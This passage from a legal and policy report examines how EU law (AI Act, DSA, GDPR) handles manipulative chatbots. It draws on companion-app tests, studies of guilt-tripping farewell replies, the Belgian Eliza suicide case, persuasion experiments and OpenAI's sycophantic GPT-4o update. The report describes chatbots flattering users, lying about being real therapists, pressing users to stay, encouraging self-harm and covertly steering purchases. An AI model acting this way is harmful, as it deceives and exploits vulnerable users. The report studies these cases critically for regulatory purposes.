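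She also considered whether content produced by a system banned under the AI Act could count as illegal content under the DSA, which would let users report it to a platform. But she expected platforms to remove only manifestly illegal content, and it is seldom clear from a post that a banned system produced it.

The better reply to her objection is that the DSA can apply without the bans. A very large service must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" and respond to them, whether or not anyone can prove that a voter was harmed. The Commission took this approach in another field on 3 December 2026, when it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated impersonations of public figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital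 Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and had failed to adopt measures that would detect fake accounts posting scams in bulk. The Commission did not have to trace one victim's losses to one advertisement. The same reasoning would suit the Romanian case, with campaigners in place of scammers.

DSA enforcement has been slow to reach that case. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) blames the delays on the complexity of the law and on political tension with the United States. A finding that arrives two years after an election cannot help the people who voted in it. Telegram, where organisers handed out the videos and instructions, was not a designated very large platform at the time, so it had no duty to assess how its channels were affecting the election.

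## Companion chatbots: Replika, Character.AI and My AI

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. It talks to one person in private, sometimes every day for months, whereas TikTok's feed and Grok's posts on X reach many people at once. Most companies that make companions earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when users stay longer.

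Replika, from the American company Luka, gives each user a single companion with an animated body. Character.AI hosts millions of user-created characters, from anime heroes to therapists. My AI is a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat that appears at the top of the user's chat list like another friend. About 40 million people have used Replika worldwide, and Character.AI has about 20 million users a month. These figures come from SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a Paris law clinic, and BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations. The two organisations published tests of all three products in May 2026.

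### Why people become attached

The clinic and BEUC identify four features that create attachment: memory, emotional mirroring, a human persona and constant availability.

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the company has to add memory separately. Typically, software saves earlier messages and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When the user writes again, the software finds the saved messages closest in meaning and adds them to the model's input. Suppose the man who lives alone mentions one March that his sister's birthday is hard because they no longer speak. If he writes the following March that he feels low, the companion may ask whether it has to do with his sister, and he may feel that somebody knows him. The company could also use these records to work out when he is easiest to persuade.

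Mirroring means that the companion's replies match the user's mood. A model that continues a gloomy conversation tends to produce gloomy text, and tuning can strengthen this tendency because people like replies that agree with them. In 2023, Luka told Italy's data protection authority that it refined Replika's model using short extracts from conversations, users' reactions to messages (such as "love" or "meaningless") and their satisfaction ratings (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). Users probably "love" sympathy more often than contradiction, but Luka's account does not show that it tuned the model to keep people in the app. The legal scholar Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, warns that a chatbot can reinforce a person's low mood by mirroring it over weeks or months, through exchanges that each seem insignificant.

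Companion chatbots seem human because they have names, faces, voices and fluent, emotional language. Some developers have experimented with typing delays and deliberate spelling mistakes. Users can become deeply involved with a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum was startled to see this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple chatbot he had written.

Companion chatbots also answer at any hour, and some send the first message. Replika adds game mechanics. Users earn points for every message, with more for longer ones, and collect coins and gems for coming back each day.

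### Relief from loneliness

The same features can comfort people. In an EU-wide survey that Krook cites, 13 percent of respondents had felt lonely most or all of the time in the previous four weeks. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research led by De Freitas, which found that companions can relieve loneliness because users feel heard. In part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week.

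A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts, or whether people who find it in an app stop looking for it elsewhere. Krook reviews studies of Replika that found both benefits and harms. Some users valued its encouragement and considered it a friend while knowing that it was software. Another study found that users became dependent on Replika in a way that resembled exploitative human relationships, because they felt that it had needs of its own that they had to meet.

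Taking a companion chatbot away can also hurt users. According to De Freitas and colleagues, users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. This is a reason for caution about Article 5 of the AI Act, because a ban would take a product away from everyone, including the people it helps.

### Six weeks with three companions

The clinic and BEUC invented three users and tested one chatbot with each. Mark, who wanted something like a girlfriend, used Replika. Maya, who wanted advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, used a "therapist" character on Character.AI. Anna, a minor, used My AI. The testers held conversations of about half an hour, without a fixed script, over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026.

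Replika moved towards romance while still in "friend" mode, proposing dates and hotel stays without being asked. Prompts to pay for the premium version became more frequent when conversations became emotionally or sexually intense, and voice messages and selfies were available only to paying users. When Mark said during a romantic exchange that he sometimes wanted to beat women, Replika validated his feelings. But it responded well in other situations, breaking off any sexual conversation that involved a minor and giving helpline numbers when Mark mentioned suicide.

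The "therapist" on Character.AI claimed expertise in domestic violence. It sometimes claimed to be a real professional and sometimes denied it, although the page always displayed a small notice under the text box that it was an AI. It recognised Maya's situation as abuse, but it offered no domestic violence hotline or presented help as optional, and its tone did not change when she mentioned that a child was in the home. It also assured her it would keep their conversations confidential.

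My AI was the most cautious. It refused to flirt with Anna and referred her to trusted adults and crisis services, and it continued to do so when she persisted. Its main fault was sometimes ending conversations abruptly while she was in distress.

Age checks were weak. Character.AI and My AI rejected a tester who gave too young an age, but then accepted the same email address with an older age, though Character.AI required an extra step or clearing the browser's data first. Replika, by contrast, blocked the address.

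SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC conclude that the tests confirm "highly manipulative and addictive practices" of varying intensity. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the tests show only what three chatbots wrote to three invented users, who could not become addicted. The tests also used a different persona for each chatbot, so My AI may have seemed safer partly because its invented user was a child.

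Maya's case is nevertheless fairly strong under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. A false claim to be a specialist is deceptive, and a notice elsewhere on the screen may not undo the deception. A real user who relied on the "therapist" instead of going to the police or a shelter would have made a decision that could lead to serious physical harm, and a company that lets a character present itself as a domestic violence specialist could foresee that harm. The authority would still have to show that the deception kept her from seeking help, since many victims of abuse do not seek help even when no one has deceived them.

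### What happens when users say goodbye

Many real chatbots behave like the companion that asks the man to stay up a little longer. De Freitas and colleagues first found that people say goodbye to chatbots in 11 to 23 percent of conversations, depending on the service, and in more than half of the longest ones. A farewell gives the software a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes as emotionally manipulative in 59 percent of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. The average for these five was 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit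 corporation runs as a well-being service, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each person with one of six messages, five of them modelled on replies found in the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
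|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Begs the user not to leave because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Protests that it has not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment explained none of the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations that people continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, often politely.

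A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the five replies. They recognised all five as manipulative. The begging and the arm-grabbing made them much more inclined to quit the app and to think that the company deserved to be sued. The hint, which had kept people longest, did not have these effects, so a regulator who relied on complaints would hear least about the most effective tactic.

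These results help an authority show that the first half of Article 5(1)(a) is met. The replies exploit politeness and curiosity, and they keep people in a conversation they had decided to end. Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such replies, which weakens any defence that they are incidental. If the AI Act's new test for sexual deepfakes applied to companions, PolyBuzz would struggle to deny that a reply it gives more than half the time is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome.

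The second half, significant harm, is much harder to prove because the measured effect is tiny. The reply closest to the one in the man's case kept people for 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If it did so every night for a year, he would lose a little over two and a half hours. The effect could be larger on someone who has grown attached to a companion over months, or it could wear off, but the experiments tested only people who were new to the chatbot, and only once. An authority would need other evidence, such as records showing that the man had stopped sleeping or seeing friends, to come close to showing significant harm.

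### The death of a Belgian man

In March 2023, the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian man had taken his own life after six weeks of intensive conversations with Eliza, a chatbot from the company Chai Research that shares its name with Weizenbaum's program. He had turned to it after becoming extremely anxious about climate change. According to the report, the chatbot consistently reinforced his fears, told him falsely that his wife and children were dead, and promised that he and it would live together in heaven. When he had doubts about ending his life, it asked why he had not done so sooner. His widow believes that he would still be alive without those conversations.

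The AI Act's bans took effect almost two years later, so they cannot apply to his death, but Krook uses the case to test them. On one reading, Eliza would plainly breach Article 5(1)(a). It manipulated the man by deepening his despair and gaining his trust, he made a decision he would not otherwise have made, and he died. The Act covers harm that accumulates, so no single message needs to have been decisive.

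Krook doubts that this reading would succeed. One obstacle is the word "purposefully", which he considers an exceptionally high bar. Chai Research wanted to create an engaging companion, and a user's death does not serve a company that wants his attention. Krook partly answers this objection by arguing that the Act judges intention by what a company could reasonably foresee. He relied on a recital in Parliament's draft, but recital 29 of the final Act likewise does not require an intention to cause harm. Since the Eliza case became public, companion makers cannot easily claim that such harm is unforeseeable. The Commission's guidelines also accept that a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, so this obstacle is probably lower than Krook suggests.

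Causation is a bigger problem, because the man was already in despair and it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. A company could also argue that the conversations were too religious or hypothetical to have led to a particular act. Krook notes that nobody brought a criminal or civil case, which may mean the evidence was lacking, though families have other reasons not to sue.

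Krook finds some support in the British case of Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old who took her own life after Instagram and Pinterest had recommended large amounts of material about depression and self-harm to her. The coroner named both her depression and "the negative effects of online content" in his conclusion. Krook calls this a precedent for the idea that content can cause self-harm as it accumulates. It is a weak legal precedent, since coroners do not decide liability and British inquests do not bind EU courts. But it shows that an official can find that a system contributed to a death without ruling out illness as another cause.

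Krook also expects "significant harm" to be difficult to prove. In the Belgian case the difficulty is again causation, because death meets any threshold. If the man had survived, the harm would be his six weeks of worsening despair. To prove that this harm was significant, an authority would have to show how much worse he had become and separate the chatbot's effect from his existing anxiety.

Article 5 also applies if significant harm is reasonably likely, so an authority could avoid some of these problems by testing how the chatbot responds to many despairing users and using the Belgian case as evidence of the risk, rather than basing its case on one death. The Act leaves open how to judge that likelihood. Suppose a companion has a million users and pushes one in 100,000 of them into serious self-harm. The harm is very unlikely for any one user, but the company should expect about ten cases.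 The authority would rely on the ten cases, because it is deciding whether the product can stay on the market. The company would argue that odds of one in 100,000 are not "reasonably likely", and that its companion may have kept more than ten people alive.

The company's precautions would matter too. After the death, Chai Research added a message directing users to support services when a conversation turned to self-harm. In tests, the message appeared only below replies in which the chatbot still recommended ways to self-harm. Because it left those dangerous replies in place, the message is poor evidence of appropriate care.

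### A lonely adult and the list of vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) would make such a case easier, because it requires neither a manipulative technique nor an impaired decision. It might have covered the Belgian man if his condition was a long-term mental impairment and therefore a disability. A few weeks of acute distress would probably not qualify.

The man who lives alone is in a weaker position. He is forty-five, healthy and solvent, and a companion chatbot that exploits him exploits his loneliness, which the Commission's guidelines exclude from the list of vulnerabilities. SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC object that this leaves out the people companions target most, as well as people who are grieving or temporarily disabled.

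He could argue that long isolation is "a specific social or economic situation" under the Act. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and in them the Commission interprets the phrase as covering stable, long-term conditions. Someone who has had no close contact with other people for years arguably fits that better than someone who is temporarily unemployed, whom the Commission includes. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, but that reason is not entirely convincing, since anyone can lose a job.

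The argument against him is that recital 29's examples, extreme poverty and membership of a minority, are social positions that others can observe. Loneliness is a feeling, and some people who live alone are not lonely. A company would also struggle to know which of its users the law protected. He would probably lose under the current guidelines, but a court could reasonably decide otherwise for someone whose isolation is severe and well documented.

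Even if he won that point, he would still have to prove a material distortion of his behaviour and significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may serve him better. It protects groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", and under the Commission's 2021 guidance, vulnerability depends on the situation. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC think companies may break the directive by advertising companions as if they had human qualities. Character.AI, for example, used to promise "AI that feels alive". Both organisations doubt that the directive covers manipulative design as well as advertising. But the Commission's guidance treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a transactional decision, and staying in a conversation with a companion that sells subscriptions is not very different.

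### Does the ban exclude psychological harm?

The summary of the clinic's report makes the broader criticism that Article 5's requirement of significant harm "is often excluding" psychological harm. This misdescribes the law. Article 5 does not limit significant harm to any type, recital 29 expressly mentions psychological health, and the guidelines also list psychological harm.

The body of the same report accepts this, explaining that lawmakers widened the ban when they removed the draft's reference to "physical or psychological" harm, and that psychological harm remains covered. The testers object instead to the threshold. They infer that psychological harm counts only when it is likely to lead to physical harm, because in the guidelines' example of a prohibited companion, dependency could lead to suicide or violence. They want the law to state that no physical injury is necessary.

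The guidelines do not support that inference very well. Their example of a lawful companion must not manipulate people in a way that is likely to cause "serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency", which suggests that dependency can be enough without an injury. But they include no threshold for how severe the dependency has to be and no way to measure it. The clinic and BEUC are right, though, that an authority is likely to start with cases in which someone was physically hurt, because those are the easiest to prove.

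They are also right that the threshold permits some manipulation. A companion chatbot may make someone feel guilty every night as long as the resulting harm is not significant. Lawmakers chose this threshold when they wrote the ban, and it leaves most of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded to other laws.

### What data protection law did instead

Italy's data protection authority was the first in Europe to act against a companion chatbot, and it used the GDPR. On 2 February 2023, after press reports and its own preliminary checks, it ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Luka blocked Replika there. In June the authority suspended the order on conditions that included an age check at registration and a better privacy policy.

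In April 2025 it decided that Luka had broken the GDPR, and it announced a €5 million fine the following month in a press release, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025). There were three grounds, all concerning the situation on 2 February 2023:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of the ways in which it used personal data.
- Its privacy policy was unclear or incomplete on essential points, such as how long it kept data.
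- It did not check users' ages, although it said that Replika was only for adults.

The third ground was the most closely related to the harm that companion chatbots can do. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It did not block children who revealed their age, and its replies could be sexually explicit. The authority treated this partly as a breach of data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect only the data it needs. A service for adults does not need children's data, so Replika breached the rule each time it admitted a child. The authority cited reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot as a sign of how serious the failings were.

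Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone or made them dependent. An adult given a proper privacy policy would still have been talking to the same chatbot. The advantage of the GDPR was that it let the authority act within days, without proving that Replika had distorted anyone's decisions or caused an injury.

The authority's decision also ordered Luka to fix problems that remained in 2025. For instance, users could change their date of birth after registering, and people rejected by the age check could get in by using private browsing and a different email address. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains the model behind Replika.

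An appeal against the fine is pending, according to the authority's notices. Luka may take encouragement from another case, in which the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the same authority had unlawfully fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The court found that the Italian authority had opened its case lawfully in January 2024 but should have handed it over once Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February.

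Luka told the Italian authority in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. If the court hearing its appeal accepts that, Luka could argue that the Dutch regulator should have taken the case. Luka would probably need firmer evidence than its own statement, since OpenAI could point to formal recognition of its EU establishment. Winning on this point would settle which regulator may fine Luka, but not whether Replika complied with the GDPR.

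### Companions under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's rules on manipulative interfaces, recommender systems and systemic risks would avoid many of these problems of proof, but they apply only to online platforms or to the largest of them. A standalone companion such as Replika is not an online platform, because it does not spread its users' content to the public. The company's own model writes the replies, and only the user sees them.

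Luka stores what users write, so Replika might count as a hosting service for those messages. That would add only basic duties, such as having a procedure for reporting illegal content, which would not help a user whose chatbot makes him feel guilty about going to bed.

| Product | Users' content made public? | Likely position under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | No | At most a hosting service |
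| Character.AI | Yes, the characters that users create and publish | Arguably an online platform for those characters, but too small to be a VLOP |
| My AI | Not by My AI, but Snapchat shares users' posts | Part of a VLOP, if My AI belongs to Snapchat's service |

Character.AI's users write and publish the characters, and its "Discover" page recommends them to others, much as a video app recommends clips. The DSA's ban on dark patterns (Article 25) and its transparency rule for recommender systems (Article 27) could therefore apply to that page. It is less clear that they cover the conversations. In Maya's case, a user may have described the "therapist", but Character.AI's model produced the claims of expertise. The service is also far too small to be a VLOP, with about 20 million monthly users worldwide.

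My AI is in a different position because it is part of Snapchat, which reports 94.7 million monthly users in the EU and is a designated VLOP. Snapchat must therefore assess risks to minors and to users' well-being. The argument that X had to include Grok in its risk assessments applies at least as well to My AI, which is built into Snapchat's list of chats. If that argument holds, the Commission could ask how My AI affects lonely teenagers without first identifying one who was harmed.

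The companion that behaved most cautiously in the tests therefore has the strictest duties under the DSA, while Replika, which makes romantic advances and offers daily rewards, has almost none. A purely private companion could not become a VLOP even with 45 million users in the EU, because it would not be an online platform.

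## General assistants: disclosure and the rules for the largest models

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, chatbots that people use for homework, code, recipes, medical worries and sometimes company. Even if such an assistant breaches none of the AI Act's bans, the Act imposes two main duties, neither of which depends on proof that the chatbot manipulated anyone. Chatbot providers must make sure that users know they are talking to an AI, and the makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce their models' large-scale risks.

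### Why most chatbots are not high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes. Systems intended for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness, are usually high-risk. The list does not include conversation, general advice or friendship, so a general assistant is not normally high-risk, even if millions of people talk to it about their debts, illnesses and divorces.

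The provider's marketing can change this. A company that sold the same assistant as a treatment for depression would probably be selling a medical device, and the rules for AI in regulated products would apply from August 2028. An employer that adapted the assistant to rank applicants would take on a provider's duties. But users don't change which rules apply by treating an assistant as their therapist, because they don't determine its intended purpose.

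### What Article 50 requires

The notice that Article 50(1) requires must reach people by the start of their first interaction with the chatbot. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before the duty took effect, are not binding. Under them, providers can choose the form of the notice, but a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the software an "assistant".

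One prominent notice is usually enough. The guidelines call for repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children, financial or health advice, and AI companions, to which users may become attached. A chatbot must also say that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it. The Character.AI "therapist" that sometimes claimed to be a real professional would be hard to defend under this rule, although the tests that found this took place before the duty applied.

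Providers do not have to tell users that a system is an AI if this would be obvious to an average consumer. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". The provider has to consider what an average member of the system's likely audience would realise, and that audience includes likely users outside the target market. The exception covers a coding tool available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. General assistants are not exempt, because their users include children, older people and people who know little about AI.

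Recommender systems fall outside Article 50(1) because they do not converse with anyone, so the fifteen-year-old's video app owes her no such notice.

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion-recognition system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page explains that people are increasingly exposed to such systems without knowing it. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A voice assistant designed to detect sadness in its user's tone would need a notice, and from December 2027 it would also be high-risk, because Annex III lists emotion recognition. Neither rule covers a companion chatbot that infers the same sadness from typed messages, though its users may reveal far more in writing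 than their voices would.

A chatbot that complies with Article 50 can still break Article 5.

### Does it help people to know?

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the idea behind Article 50(1) on 1,500 British adults in the week before it took effect. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group received no notice. Another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal.

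| What people saw | Average rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because almost everyone already knew that they had talked to an AI. The share was 98 or 99 percent in every group, including the one without a label. The man who lives alone also knows that his companion is software, so he would learn nothing new from an hourly reminder.

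Labelling a message as AI-generated can fail to make it less persuasive, even when the label tells readers something they didn't know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a written message about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. In the unlabelled group, 39 percent thought a human had written it. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) likewise reports that, in conversations, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human, both immediately and five weeks later.

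Other studies suggest that disclosure can reduce AI's influence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment with 554 people in which talking to a language model weakened their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The effect was stronger when they thought they were talking to a human. Two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. It makes sense that labels would matter more for images than for arguments, because a picture stops being evidence that something happened once people learn that software made it, while an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. These results support Article 50's rules on labelling deepfakes more than its notice for chatbots.

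Disclosing the purpose of a conversation may help more, but the evidence is mixed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose one from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 22.4 percent with an ordinary search engine that moved those books up the results, and 61.2 percent with a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers warned people about the chatbot's promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", the share was still 55.5 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

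Perhaps people discount a campaigner's arguments more readily than a shop assistant's suggestions, or care less about being steered when choosing a free book. The warning also revealed less than the full instructions in the British experiment. In any case, Article 50 does not require providers to disclose a chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they target people.

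The Commission's guidelines take a small step in that direction by expecting AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, to disclose whom they are acting for. That may not be enough, because in the British experiment the researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy, yet only the group that saw the instructions became much harder to persuade. A disclosure rule would also need audits to check that companies report their instructions truthfully, and users might learn to ignore the notice, as they do with cookie banners.

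### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's other duty applies to the model, the trained network on which a company builds its assistant. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

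The maker of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering. The AI Office enforces these duties.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories must always assess. Three are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and humans losing control of a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, defined as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot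 reasonably detect.

This definition is broader than Article 5 in some ways, since it includes beliefs as well as behaviour, and persuasion as well as deception, and does not require anyone to identify an injured person. But the target must be a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker, so the definition does not cover the man whose companion chatbot keeps him up at night. A model that had the same effect on ten million people might qualify, although this would fit better under public mental health. The Code lists public mental health among the examples signatories must draw on when they look for further systemic risks, but not among the four risks they must always assess.

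Before releasing a new model, a signatory describes how the risk might arise, for instance through a political party that uses the model for thousands of covert conversations with voters. It then collects evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with the limits in its own safety framework. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It usually has to bring in independent evaluators too, and it reports to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release.

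The company largely decides how much risk is acceptable, though it has to justify its criteria. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation does not specify how many people's views a model may change, or by how much, before the risk becomes unacceptable.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the smaller signatories probably make no model that the safety chapter covers. xAI signed only that chapter, which is the one relevant to Grok's risks. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and said the Code restricts innovation. Article 55 still binds non-signatories whose models meet its criteria, but they must demonstrate compliance another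 way.

### How much can a chatbot change people's minds?

The largest trial so far suggests that Article 55 may select the wrong models, at least for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by nearly 12 points out of 100. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

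Size mattered less than the researchers' choices about training and instructions. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained with about a thirteenth of the computation in the Act's threshold, shifted opinions by about 6 points. The researchers then had it draft at least twelve replies at every turn and send the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect to about 9 points, the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. The experiment shows that a company can make a chatbot much more persuasive without training a larger one, but not that a small model could do this alone, because the model that chose the replies was itself based on GPT-4o.

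The instruction that made models most persuasive was to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Relying on evidence more than tailoring seems closer to persuasion than manipulation, but a user who changes her mind because of twenty-five claims, several of them false, has not made a well-informed decision.

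Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments in persuading 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Its advantage came from the amount of information it could produce. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

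These experiments measure the effects of a persuasive conversation once it has begun, and many participants know what to expect. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants in a *Nature* study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to reproduce everyday use by giving 3,160 American voters a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The covert arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, the covert arguments would produce a change of about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish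 from zero, and the open conversation a change of about 21 points.

The main obstacle was that the assistant lacked opportunities to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy, 40 percent of the covert group never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned it. A secretly slanted assistant is therefore less alarming than the survey experiments suggest, but not harmless, because people who ask which candidate to vote for or which book to buy raise the subject themselves. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot instructed to hide its intent still led 40.7 percent of people to a sponsored book.

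If an assistant used by ten million voters changed one vote in a hundred, it would change 100,000 votes. Probably none of those voters could prove significant harm under Article 5, yet the combined effect could decide an election. Article 55 is better suited to this problem because it concerns the effect on the population.

### What companies publish about manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks and said it would address the problem through its usage policies and other measures. But by signing the Code a few months later, it committed to assessing manipulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework that September.

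The most detailed published test comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) expands on the results in the model card that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers tested the model on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with it. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In some, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency, while in others they told it not to deceive anyone.

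In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the chatbot's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8 percent when they had not. But the chatbot was about equally good at changing people's minds in both cases. An authority that counts manipulative sentences in a chatbot's replies may therefore have evidence of a prohibited technique but not that it distorted anyone's decision.

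Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act and the Code define manipulation mainly by its outcome. They argue that it is also wrong as a process, because it undermines a person's reasoning even if nothing bad follows. Their experiments could not test for significant harm because causing it would be unethical. They also found large differences between India and the other two countries, and warned that results from one region may not apply elsewhere. None of the three countries is in the EU, so the results would be weaker evidence if Google wanted to use them to show that it complies with EU law.

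### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and accidentally made it manipulative. Users soon began posting examples of excessive flattery. In one widely shared exchange, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication, and the model praised the decision. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

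OpenAI said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used in training had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on quality alone. If approval counts half as much as quality, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.05 to 1.00, and training pushes the model, although nobody asked for it, towards flattery.

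The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

Article 5 was already in force, and the episode comes close to the Commission's example of a system that learns manipulation from human raters. OpenAI could argue that the manipulation was incidental and that it withdrew the update quickly. An authority could cite the missing test and the testers' doubts. To show significant harm after three days of flattery, the authority would probably need a case like that of the user who stopped taking medication, with evidence that the chatbot influenced the decision.

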